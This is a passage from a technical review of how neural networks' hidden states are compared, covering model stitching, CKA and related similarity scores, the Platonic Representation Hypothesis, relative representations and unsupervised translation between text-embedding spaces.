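Two objections remain. The first is that the colour network was trained on images containing digits, so its early layers may pass shapes through even though its task doesn't require them, and the shape network may then be receiving the shapes it was trained to use. The experiments with colour patches and noise rule out this leak, but they are open to the second objection, that they use a foreign task, so no single experiment in the paper avoids both.

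The other objection is that the untrained-sender control of Bansal and colleagues would have shown that the test was too easy. In the matched-image experiment, senders with random weights also raised the shape network above its own accuracy, though by less than trained senders did. Smith and colleagues reply that this supports their view, since untrained layers also keep classes apart. A linear probe on an untrained ResNet-18 classified the colour of a patch with 100% accuracy at every depth. Both points seem right. The control detects the easy cases, but it can't distinguish a sender that has learned the receiver's cue from one that has learned a different cue equally well.

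The objection that the task is foreign to the receiver also largely doesn't apply when the ImageNet network is stitched into the Stylized one. Both networks sort images into the same 1,000 categories, and the stitching layer was trained on ordinary photographs, which the receiver can classify by itself. From the third cut onwards, the stitched network outperformed the receiver alone. The evidence is weaker in another way, because photographs contain both shape and texture, and nobody knows exactly how much of each the two networks keep.

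The same experiments weaken the "more is better" argument that a sender must have the better representation if it improves a receiver. A network trained only on plain colour patches raised the shape network's accuracy on the matched images from 97.8% to 99.9%. With the roles reversed, the shape network raised the patch network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, so the argument implies that each has a better representation than the other. The shape network also improved when stitched to itself, from 97.8% to 99.5%, presumably because the stitching layer learned to use the background colours. A gain is therefore informative about the sender only if it exceeds the gain from stitching the receiver to itself with the same type of layer.

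### Fitting to the receiver's usual states

A stitching layer might produce unusual states that happen to work. One remedy is direct matching, which trains the layer to reproduce the receiver's usual states. Balogh and Jelasity compared direct matching with task-loss matching on a test that any similarity measure should pass: within one network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. They used ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10.

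| How often each method picked the right layer | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, task-loss matching | 64% | 24% |
| Same network, direct matching | 100% | 100% |
| Different starting weights, task-loss matching | 35% | 10% |
| Different starting weights, direct matching | 66% | 12% |

Under task-loss matching, a layer's best replacement was often some other layer rather than the layer itself. In the lower two rows, the correct match was the layer at the same position in a separately trained network. There, direct matching helped with the ResNets but hardly at all with the transformers, where guessing at random among twelve layers would be right about 8% of the time.

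Balogh and Jelasity also tested the hacking explanation. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the receiver's usual states from the states that unrelated images produce. For most of the task-loss stitches, the detector completely separated the mapped states from the usual ones, even though the hybrids were accurate. This happened even in some cases where they had joined a layer to itself and started the stitching layer at the identity map, which is a perfect solution. Training had moved the stitching layer to a different solution that worked through unfamiliar states. Whenever direct matching gave high accuracy, the detector classified the mapped states as normal. These results are much better evidence of hacking than the distances that Hernandez and colleagues measured.

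Direct matching would also, at least in principle, prevent the stitched network from succeeding in the foreign-task experiments. If the stitching layer were fitted on colour patches, it would learn to reproduce the hidden states that the digit network produces for those patches, so the hybrid would do no better on them than the digit network does. The layer also could not learn shifted labels, because direct matching doesn't use labels.

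Direct matching doesn't solve the problem of shortcuts, however. Suppose that each class in the matched images has shrunk almost to a point in both networks. The directly matched layer then has to send the sender's average for red to the receiver's average for "0", and likewise for the other classes, which is what the map RM⁺ does. So where classes cluster tightly, as they tend to in late layers, direct matching and the class-average trick produce the same kind of map, and direct matching should report similarity between a network that responds to colour and one that responds to shape.

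### Checking what the sender ignores

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* confirms this prediction with a different shortcut. The researchers added coloured pixels to CIFAR-10 images so that their colour identified the class. A network trained on these images scored barely above chance without the pixels. They stitched it into a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, using the images with the added pixels. Both networks could already classify these images, the receiver about as well as plain ones. In the deep layers, every standard way of training the stitching layer, including direct matching, gave high similarity.

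The paper addresses this by testing inputs that the sender cannot distinguish. For each training image, the researchers start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until the sender's hidden state at the cut is almost the same as for the original image. The rest of the hybrid therefore receives almost the same input from both images. If the receiver relies on the same features as the sender, it should also respond to both images in the same way. If the sender's hidden state encodes only a coloured pixel, the new image may contain that pixel and otherwise be noise, and the receiver will not classify it as a cat.

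They then train the stitching layer on the new inputs, using the receiver's response to each as the target, and test the hybrid on ordinary images. If the two networks ignore the same things, the receiver's responses are sensible and the stitching layer learns a good map. Otherwise, the layer trains on meaningless responses and the hybrid fails. The target has to come from the receiver. Training on the true labels reproduces the earlier result, because a label stays the same however the receiver responds to the new input.

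The researchers scored each hybrid by how closely its probabilities for all the classes matched those of the receiver alone. Under the new method, the shortcut network's agreement soon fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. A sender that differed from the receiver only in its starting weights lost less agreement, and one trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR fell between the two.

A second experiment showed that a stitching layer can learn a shortcut by itself. The researchers joined an ImageNet network to a CIFAR-10 network and trained the stitching layer on images with added pixels that gave away the label, a cue absent from both networks' training data. Standard stitched networks came to depend on these pixels, whichever way the layer was trained. The new method removed most of this dependence, often nearly all of it.

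This comes closer to testing informational similarity than ordinary stitching does. Holding the sender's state fixed while changing the image directly tests whether the receiver's state contains information about the input that the sender's state lacks. But this covers only half of the definition, because a sender whose state contains all the receiver's information and much more would still pass. A full comparison also requires repeating the test with the networks' roles swapped.

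The method has been less reliable on large transformers. On one vision transformer, the version that matches the receiver's outputs could not recover good agreement even when the researchers stitched the network to itself. They also note that there is no independent measure of similarity to check the scores against, so they rely on cases where the right ordering seems obvious, all of which involve image classifiers.

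### Stitching in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega approach the problem through information theory. They count only usable information: the amount by which a state lowers the prediction error of the best reader in some permitted set. Almudévar and Ortega apply this to stitching by taking as the permitted readers the receiver's later layers, either alone or with any allowed stitching layer in front. The usable information about the label that the receiver's state adds to the sender's is then

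max(0, lowest error of the hybrid − error of the receiver)

with error measured by cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. This is the stitching penalty, with negative values set to zero. So the penalty does measure information, but only information about the label, and only as far as these particular readers can use it.

Their argument for what a good stitch proves rests on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem which says that processing cannot create information. For any stitching layer s,

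I(Y; s(Z₁)) ≤ I(Y; Z₁)

where Y is the label and Z₁ the sender's state. Whatever the receiver learns about the label from the mapped state must already have been in Z₁. If the hybrid does as well as anyone could do with the receiver's own state Z₂, then Z₁ holds at least as much information about the label as Z₂ does. It may hold more, so one stitch can't establish that the two are equal. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require a good stitch in each direction, and score a pair by the worse of the two.

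Requiring stitching to work in both directions makes a difference in practice. In a test of 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, the two directions often worked about equally well, but in many pairs one worked far better than the other. Hernandez and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, with late-to-early stitches succeeding and early-to-late stitches failing. The idea of usable information helps explain this. An early layer always contains enough information to compute a later one, since the layers in between do so, but a linear stitching layer is too weak to do the same computation. Late-to-early stitches succeed because the class is already in a form that a linear map can use.

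The published proof infers that Z₂ adds nothing to Z₁ because Z₁ holds at least as much information about the label as Z₂, but this doesn't follow. For example, if the four classes are red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, one state might record only the colour and the other only the shape. Each narrows four options to two, so they hold equal amounts of information about the label, yet each would add something to the other. A stitch between them could still succeed if the receiver's later layers happened to respond correctly to a colour signal that its own early layers never produce. The inference is valid when each state completely determines the label, because then neither can add information about it.

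The colour and shape networks both classify the matched images almost without error, and the stitches between them work in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega's definition correctly counts them as functionally similar, because they hold the same information about the label. However, they hold different information about the image. A two-way stitching test cannot show this difference, because the label is the same whether a network uses colour or shape.

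A more detailed task leaves less room for such differences. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two states that match on a fine-grained task must also match on any coarser version of it. In CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, similarity scores for the groups were almost always at least as high as those for the separate classes. Functional and informational similarity coincide when the task is to reconstruct the whole input. Sorting images into ten classes requires far less detail, so two networks can match well on CIFAR-10 and still hold different information about nearly everything else in the picture.

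### What a failed stitch shows

A stitched network's failure is also ambiguous. Training may have missed a good map. When Smith and colleagues retrained one poor stitch from noise into VGG19, another image classifier, its accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the stitching layer's random starting weights. A good map may also exist but not be linear, or the sender may perform poorly on its own task, as the Stylized network did.

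Direct matching can also fail because a small error at the cut may have a large effect on the receiver's later layers. In Mai and colleagues' large vision models, directly matched layers reproduced the receiver's state at the cut almost exactly, but at early cuts the small remaining errors grew through the later layers, and the final states were much further off. Hernandez and colleagues could not get high accuracy from direct matching even with 30 passes through the training data, whereas task-loss matching had needed four.

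Because task-loss matching is so permissive, a failed stitch is more informative than a successful one. Balogh and Jelasity don't accept success as evidence that two layers are similar, but they do accept failure as evidence that the layers differ. Failure supports that conclusion only if training went well. Researchers can check this by training from several starting points, including a direct-matching solution, and by confirming that the same layer works when they stitch each network to itself.

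*What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026), a particle physics study, uses such a control to help locate missing information. It compares two networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. ParT is much better at rejecting unwanted jets than Lund-ParT, which works from a summary of each jet called the primary Lund plane. With Lund-ParT as sender and ParT as receiver, the hybrid's rejection rate stayed below half of ParT's own. The hybrid did at least as well at every depth as Lund-ParT stitched to itself, so connecting to ParT caused no additional loss. This makes a poor stitching layer a less likely explanation than Lund-ParT's states lacking information that ParT needed and that its better later layers could not restore.

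## What do similarity scores such as CKA tell us about readability?

Similarity scores need only the two networks' hidden states for the same inputs, whereas a stitching result depends on how well the stitching layer trained and which labels the researcher chose. A 2025 survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, counts centered kernel alignment (CKA) among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. But such scores are at best indirect evidence about what a receiver could do with a sender's states, because no receiver is run on them.

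### What CKA measures

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues adapted CKA from older statistical work. CKA compares pairs of inputs instead of matching up features. For example, if one network gives two photographs similar states, the score depends on whether the other network does too.

To compute it, subtract from each feature its average over all the inputs. Then, within each network, take the dot product of the states for every pair of inputs, which gives a table with one row and one column per input. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors, and it runs from 0 to 1. An equivalent formula uses covariances:

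CKA(X, Y) = ‖Cov(X, Y)‖² / (‖Cov(X)‖ × ‖Cov(Y)‖)

X and Y are the two networks' states. Cov(X, Y) is the matrix of covariances between each feature of X and each feature of Y, and Cov(X) is the matrix of covariances among the features of X. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This version, linear CKA, measures closeness with the dot product. Other versions use a different measure, such as the RBF kernel, which gives more weight to nearby pairs. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF CKA mostly gave similar results, and most later work uses linear CKA.

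Rotating all the states, reordering their neurons or multiplying everything by the same number leaves CKA unchanged. In the earlier example with stripes and hooves, both the swapped and the rotated states would score 1 against the originals. Doubling only the stripes feature does change the score. If the two features are uncorrelated and vary equally, CKA drops to 0.86, even though the next layer could cancel the change by halving one weight.

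Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a score that does not ignore every invertible linear change. They prove that a score that does so is useless when layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because all such layers get the same score. They also argue that scale carries information, because networks with different starting weights end up with similar large principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. In their tests, CKA could identify corresponding layers in such networks, but an older measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), could not.

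CCA looks for weighted sums of one network's features that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's, then averages the correlations or their squares. It ignores all invertible linear changes to either network's features. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as very similar to CCA, but with more weight on directions that vary more. Procrustes distance rotates one set of states to lie as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining gap. If both sets have a total variance of 1, the distance runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2. Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only which inputs are close together. It finds each input's k nearest neighbours in both networks and reports the average share that the two lists have in common.

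### Two examples where the score misleads

The earlier case of random numbers appended to a hidden state can be worked out exactly. Suppose one network's state has 10 independent features, each with a variance of 1. The other network's state has the same 10 features plus 1,000 more that are pure noise. Cov(X, Y) contains ten ones and is otherwise zero, so the numerator is 10. The norms in the denominator are √10 and √1010, which gives

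CKA = 10 / (√10 × √1010) = √(10/1010) ≈ 0.10

The score is close to its minimum, yet a linear stitch from the larger state to the smaller one loses nothing.

Now let a, b and c be independent features with variance 1. The receiver's own state is (10a, b) and the sender's is (10a, c). The only non-zero entry in Cov(X, Y) is the variance of 10a, which is 100, so the numerator is 10,000. Each norm in the denominator is √(100² + 1²) = √10,001, so CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. But the sender's state contains no information about b, so if the receiver's task is to classify whether b is positive, the hybrid can do no better than chance.

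| Measure | 10 features against the same 10 plus noise | (10a, b) against (10a, c) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.10 | 0.9999 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect fit) | 1.80 | 0.02 |
| Best linear stitch | No loss | Fails if the task needs b |

CCA does best here, but only because these figures assume unlimited data. With 1,000 images, the network with 1,010 features would get a perfect CCA score against any ten features, because 1,010 features are enough to fit any set of values on 1,000 images.

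In the second example, b accounts for about 1% of the variance in the receiver's state but only about 0.01% of the CKA calculation, because CKA squares the variances. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that when one principal component changes, the effect on CKA grows with the square of that component's variance.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a fall in CKA similar to the one in the first example, for otherwise identical states when irrelevant noise is strong. But a low score doesn't require an unusual amount of noise. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that copying features is enough to lower CKA, and that it can approach zero between two networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network holds a thousand copies of feature a and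 one of feature b, and the other holds one copy of a and a thousand of b. CKA between them is about 0.002, although a linear map can convert either state into the other exactly.

Real networks seem to keep useful information in directions that vary little. Csiszárik and colleagues restricted their stitching layers to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Choosing those dimensions by direct matching, which favours the directions with the most variance, gave clearly worse performance than training the same narrow layer on the task.

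### Where CKA and stitching disagree in practice

Bansal and colleagues computed CKA for many of the pairs they had stitched. The CKA and stitching results differed most clearly for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with labels and one trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. CKA was lower for this pair than for two label-trained networks with different starting weights, but the stitching results showed no such gap.

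They conclude that the two networks differ only in directions that don't matter for classification. That may be right, but if the networks hold quite different information about the image that classification doesn't need, the low CKA accurately reflects how different they are.

CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images was as low as 0 at some layers, and CKA between networks of very different widths was 0.7 to 0.9. The stitching experiments showed that a stronger network's layers could improve a weaker one, which could not be inferred from these scores. By both measures, though, the early layers of untrained networks were similar to those of trained ones.

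Bansal and colleagues also describe a case in which CKA would be too high. Shuffling the positions in a convolutional network's grid, in the same way for every image, only reorders the numbers, so CKA stays at 1. But the receiver's later layers rely on the original arrangement, which a 1×1 convolution can't restore.

Csiszárik and colleagues used CKA differently, to compare the mapped states with the receiver's usual ones. They started a stitching layer at the direct-matching solution and trained it on the task. CKA fell as the hybrid improved. They then stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and added a training penalty for high CKA. CKA dropped below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged. For comparison, their ordinary stitches between separately trained ResNets averaged 0.92.

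The falling CKA scores in these results may be accurate, since Balogh and Jelasity's detectors also found that task-loss training moves the mapped states away from the receiver's usual ones. But the receiver can still use states that are unfamiliar to it. A high score doesn't guarantee usable states either, because rotating a solution leaves its CKA score unchanged, and the receiver can't use most of the rotated versions. This makes CKA unsuitable as a target for fitting a stitching layer.

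### Testing the scores against behaviour

Ideally, a similarity measure would respond only to differences that affect what a network can do. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, a variant of CCA, against this standard, mainly on BERT, an early transformer language model.

In one experiment, researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and at each stage trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a distance from the original layer as large once it reached the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different starting weights. CKA didn't reach that level until 97% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance reached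 it at about 85%, with the probe at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with the probe at 75%. A linear probe is about the simplest possible receiver, so a sender's hidden states can lose much of the information a receiver uses while CKA still rates them as close to the originals as a retrained model's would be.

PWCCA had the opposite weakness. It placed the seventh layer of one BERT model further from the seventh layer of a separately trained BERT model than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did much better on this test.

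Ding and colleagues then checked more broadly whether networks that are further apart also behave more differently. Each figure below is a rank correlation between distance and difference in behaviour, so 1 would be ideal:

| What varied, and the behaviour compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer; sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting weights and deleted components; sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
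| Fine-tuning run; accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs; accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs; accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

No measure is best in every case, though Procrustes distance is always close to the best. The last two rows give the most reason to doubt that geometry can predict behaviour. These models had learned the same task from the same data but differed in how they handled unfamiliar sentences, and none of the measures tracked that difference well.

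Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, asked how far CKA can move while a network's behaviour stays the same. Take a set of hidden states, leave a subset S where it is, and shift all the others by the same distance in one direction. They prove that as the distance grows, CKA between the original and the altered set approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

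where ρ is the share of states in S, x is any of the original states after centring, and D estimates how many directions the states effectively vary in. The limit can be tiny. Suppose there are 10,000 states with D equal to 25, and a single state of typical length moves very far away. CKA falls to about 0.0005, although 9,999 of the states are exactly where they were.

If a shift like this runs parallel to the boundary between two classes, the same linear classifier works before and after it. The researchers confirmed this on CIFAR-10 by moving the last-layer states of one class without crossing any boundary. CKA fell towards 0, but one linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the states correctly in both versions.

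They also retrained a whole network to produce CKA values they chose between its own layers, while keeping its outputs close to the original's. Accuracy was 85.9% for the original network, 85.5% when all the layers were made to score as alike, and 85.4% when they were made to score as different as possible. Another network, also with 85.5% accuracy, was trained so that the chart of scores between its layers formed a picture of a Christmas tree. In one manipulated network that they inspected, training had moved a group of states from a single class far away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

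These manipulations are deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on every use of CKA. The results matter most when nobody knows how a network was made, as with many downloaded models. They do show that CKA doesn't measure function, since it can take almost any value while the function stays the same.

### Too few inputs

CKA scores also come out too high when there are few inputs. For two unrelated sets of d independent features with equal variance, measured on n inputs, the score is close to d/(n + d) instead of 0. With 1,000 features and 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.5. The effect is smaller in real networks, whose features are correlated, but it still makes wide networks look more alike than narrow ones.

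*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version, which replaces each of the three terms in the formula with an unbiased estimate and can therefore go below zero. This removes most of the inflation, but not all of it, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally still biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator and proposes a related distance with better statistical behaviour. A simpler remedy is to use more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models became stable at about 10,000 images, and that a version focused on very close pairs needed 30,000.

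### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The inflation matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks grow more capable, their hidden states converge on a shared model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's theory that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms. The hypothesis resembles the "Anna Karenina" scenario but also covers networks trained on different kinds of input. If the convergence were complete, a vision model's states and a language model's would differ by little more than a rotation and a change of scale, and a linear map could convert one into the other.

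Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave each image to a vision model and its caption to a language model, then computed the overlap between each item's 10 nearest neighbours in the two models, using the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models, but the trend was only weak when similarity was measured with CKA.

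Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two ways in which larger models get higher scores by chance. They are wider, which inflates measures such as CKA. They also have more layers, so taking the best of all the layer pairs gives more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, recomputed the best score over all the layer pairs, and repeated this many times. This shows what unrelated data would produce. If τ is the level that shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

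(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

So a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same kind of data as the original study. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart inputs are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures differ both in what they compare and in whether they use close neighbours or the whole set.

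The surviving result depends on the number of images. With only 1,024, an item's 10 nearest neighbours may not be very near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) added more candidates, up to 15 million, and the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135, or a little over one shared neighbour in ten, to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 with the same candidates added, so a larger collection doesn't make every pair's overlap fall this far.

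The states (10a, b) and (10a, c) show how this can happen. With few inputs, a determines which inputs are closest, so the two networks mostly agree. With millions of inputs, many have almost the same a, so b determines which are closest in one network and c in the other, and the networks no longer agree.

When Koepke and colleagues defined each neighbourhood as the nearest 1% of the collection, so that it grew as the collection did, the overlap held steady. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased the similarity only up to a point. On ImageNet photographs with detailed captions, CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of the level found between two vision models. A stricter measure, which compares the full ranking of distances between pairs, reached only 51 to 58%. Three directions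 accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, which explains why its figure was higher.

They also checked whether the original trend has continued. Recent language models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge were no longer more closely aligned with DINOv2. The trend partly held on two older tests of language prediction and common sense. Part of the disagreement between images and text may come from the method, because nearest-neighbour overlap assumes one correct caption per image, and the score drops when there are several.

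The evidence now favours a modest version of the hypothesis, in which separately trained models sort the world into similar broad groups. This gives some reason to expect that a language model can use a vision model's states for coarse distinctions, but little reason to expect the two models' states to be interchangeable. Low overlap between the states doesn't rule out a trained map between them, however.

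### What to expect of a receiver

If CKA is exactly 1 on the inputs tested, the two tables of dot products are identical apart from a constant factor, so one network's states on those inputs are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. A linear map that can mix all the features will convert the states perfectly in either direction, but the receiving network still needs that map to use them.

The guarantee doesn't hold for scores below 1, but a high score based on many inputs still supports a prediction about direct matching. *Contravariance Theory* proves that high linear CKA implies a good fit by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights. In the example with (10a, b) and (10a, c), the best linear map reproduces 99% of the variance in the receiver's state. The receiver then works only if it doesn't need the other 1%. A receiver that sorts images into a few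 broad classes probably doesn't need it, because such classes tend to differ in the directions that vary most. A receiver that has to recover a small detail might need it, and the score doesn't show whether it does.

A low CKA score is almost no help in predicting whether the receiver can read the sender's states. Those states may lack information the receiver needs, or they may contain all of it along with noise, extra copies or one displaced class. A regression from the sender's states to the receiver's can distinguish some of these cases, and unlike CKA, its result depends on which network is the sender. In the example with 1,000 noise features, the regression explains all the variance when the sender has the larger state and 1% when it has the smaller one. A poor fit still doesn't show that the receiver can't read the states, because it may ignore most of what the regression fails to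 reproduce. The only way to settle that is to train the stitching layer and run the receiver.

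## Can hidden states be carried between different kinds of model?

Most of the stitches so far joined networks of the same design, trained on similar images. Networks can also differ in architecture, size, training data or modality (the type of input, such as images or text). How well hidden states transfer between networks depends partly on what information must be preserved, because an input's broad topic transfers far more easily than its exact content.

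### Vision models trained in different ways

The earlier stitch fed hidden states from DINOv2, which was trained without text, into SigLIP 2, which was trained with text. It did badly at layer 2 of 24 until Mai and colleagues changed the training method. They also tested later cuts and the opposite direction. The table shows the hybrids' accuracy in percent on the same satellite images, by the layer where they cut both models. In the rows marked "repaired", they trained the hybrid to match the receiver's final hidden states before training it on the task.

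| Sender and training | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, task loss only | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2, repaired | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP 2, task loss only | 38.7 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| SigLIP 2, repaired | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

Ordinary training did worst at early cuts in both directions, and the repair helped most there. A purely linear stitching layer usually came within a few points of these two-layer ones, except at the layer 2 cut with DINOv2 as the sender, where it reached only 26.1% even with the repair.

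One older model, CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, remained a poor sender. Hybrids with CLIP as the sender did better than CLIP itself but worse than the stronger receiver stitched to itself. CLIP worked well as a receiver. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender discards details that the receiver's later layers can't restore. Bansal and colleagues found the same asymmetry with narrow and wide networks.

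The repaired method also works without labels from the final task. Mai and colleagues trained stitching layers at layer 22 on 1.1 million general images, only to match the receiver's final states, and then fitted a linear probe for each task. On satellite images, this scored less than one percentage point lower than training on satellite images, and on photographs of animals it did slightly better. As with direct matching, a stitching layer trained this way can't learn an arbitrary pairing of inputs with answers. However, stitching at layer 22 leaves only two of the receiver's layers in use.

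In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) joined layers much further apart, including very early layers of one classifier and very late layers of another. Traft also joined the lower layers of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a transformer, and the hybrid's ImageNet accuracy was close to that of the original networks. This required changing the usual method by resizing the sender's grids through interpolation, using nonlinear stitching layers, and narrowing the middle of those layers to save computation. A connector from an early layer to a late one has to replace the processing in between, so its success is better evidence that the parts can be reused than that the two networks encode images alike.

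Choosing where to join two networks is a separate problem. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, looked for a score that would pick out a set of good stitches between a small and a large Swin transformer. Their method puts a linear probe after each block of each network and compares the class probabilities that the probes predict for the same images. It recovered 88.9% of the set, compared with 33.3% for direct matching and 5.5% for CKA. They fine-tune the stitched networks afterwards, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well frozen parts work together.

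None of these experiments included a wrong-input control, in which the receiver gets the sender's state for a different input, but they hardly needed one. A stitched classifier gets the image only through the sender, so the state for a different image would lead it to the wrong label. The control is essential when the receiver can also read the input directly, as most of the language models below could.

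### Shared anchors in place of a stitching layer

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, found a way to join networks without training a stitching layer at all. They had noticed that when the same network trains several times from different random weights, the coordinates of its hidden states change but the angles between the states stay nearly the same. A description that uses only angles should therefore mean the same thing in every version. They build one as follows:

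1. Choose a fixed list of inputs, called anchors. In several experiments there were 300.
2. Run each network on the anchors and record its hidden states.
3. For any new input x, compute the cosine of the angle between its state and each anchor's state. The resulting list of numbers, r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ)), is the relative representation of x.
4. Train a receiver on the relative representations from one sender. Afterwards, feed it those from another sender, with no further training.

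In the earlier example with stripes and hooves, let the tiger (1, 0) and the horse (0, 1) be the anchors. An okapi, which has hooves and some stripes, might have the state (0.5, 1). Its cosines are 0.45 with the tiger and 0.89 with the horse. In the network whose features are rotated by 45 degrees, the okapi's state is (−0.35, 1.06), but the anchors have rotated too, so the cosines are unchanged. A receiver trained on these two numbers therefore gets the same input from either network.

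The method is less flexible than a linear stitching layer. If a third network doubles the stripes feature, the okapi's state becomes (1, 1) and both cosines become 0.71. A linear layer could undo the doubling. Shifting all the states in one direction also changes the cosines, unless the network keeps its states centred. The receiver must also have been trained on relative representations, so the method can't show whether an ordinary frozen receiver can use another network's state.

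Moschella and colleagues tested the method on text classifiers with different language models as senders. The anchors for different languages were matched texts, such as an English review and its translation. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, in percent:

| Task | Receiver's own sender | Another sender, relative | Another sender, states copied in |
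|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question, different architecture | 88.1 | 75.9 | 21.5 |
| Good or bad review, different architecture | 85.1 | 72.4 | 49.6 |
| Exact star rating, different architecture | 48.9 | 33.2 | 19.0 |
| Good or bad review, English receiver and Spanish sender | 90.1 | 82.8 | 43.7 |
| Good or bad review, English receiver and Japanese sender | 90.1 | 65.7 | 48.7 |

The scores in the last column are close to chance, so the anchors are responsible for the transfer. Scores still drop a good deal when a receiver is paired with a different sender, and they drop more when the task needs finer distinctions. With image models, receivers that scored 80–92% with their own senders on the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 scored 53–85% with other senders. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the range fell from 73–82% to 31–62%.

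Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, using 300 shared anchor words. A word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself, but only about half of its ten nearest neighbours were the same. The method can therefore identify a word reliably but lose much of how each model relates it to other words. Moschella (2024) reports in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* that a direct map between two models' states also works with only partly matched data.

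### Translation without matched inputs

Anchors require inputs that both networks have processed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed this requirement for text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search system can find texts with similar meanings. They imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of such vectors but has neither the texts nor the model that produced the vectors. Their method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the space of a model the attacker has.

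The training data are two collections of vectors, one from each model, computed from different texts. Small neural networks map each model's vectors into a shared space, and from there into either model's own space. Training uses discriminators, which are networks that learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, to make the translations more realistic. It also penalizes any difference between a vector and the result of translating it to the other space and back, and any change in the dot products between pairs of vectors. Jha and colleagues tried removing parts of this scheme for one pair of models, and every removal they tested reduced exact matches to zero.

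The experiments covered every combination of five text models. Three of the five are built on BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so pairs with different base models are a better test of it. For those pairs, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others in 82 to 100% of cases. The cosine between the translated and correct vectors averaged 0.74 to 0.87, depending on the pair.

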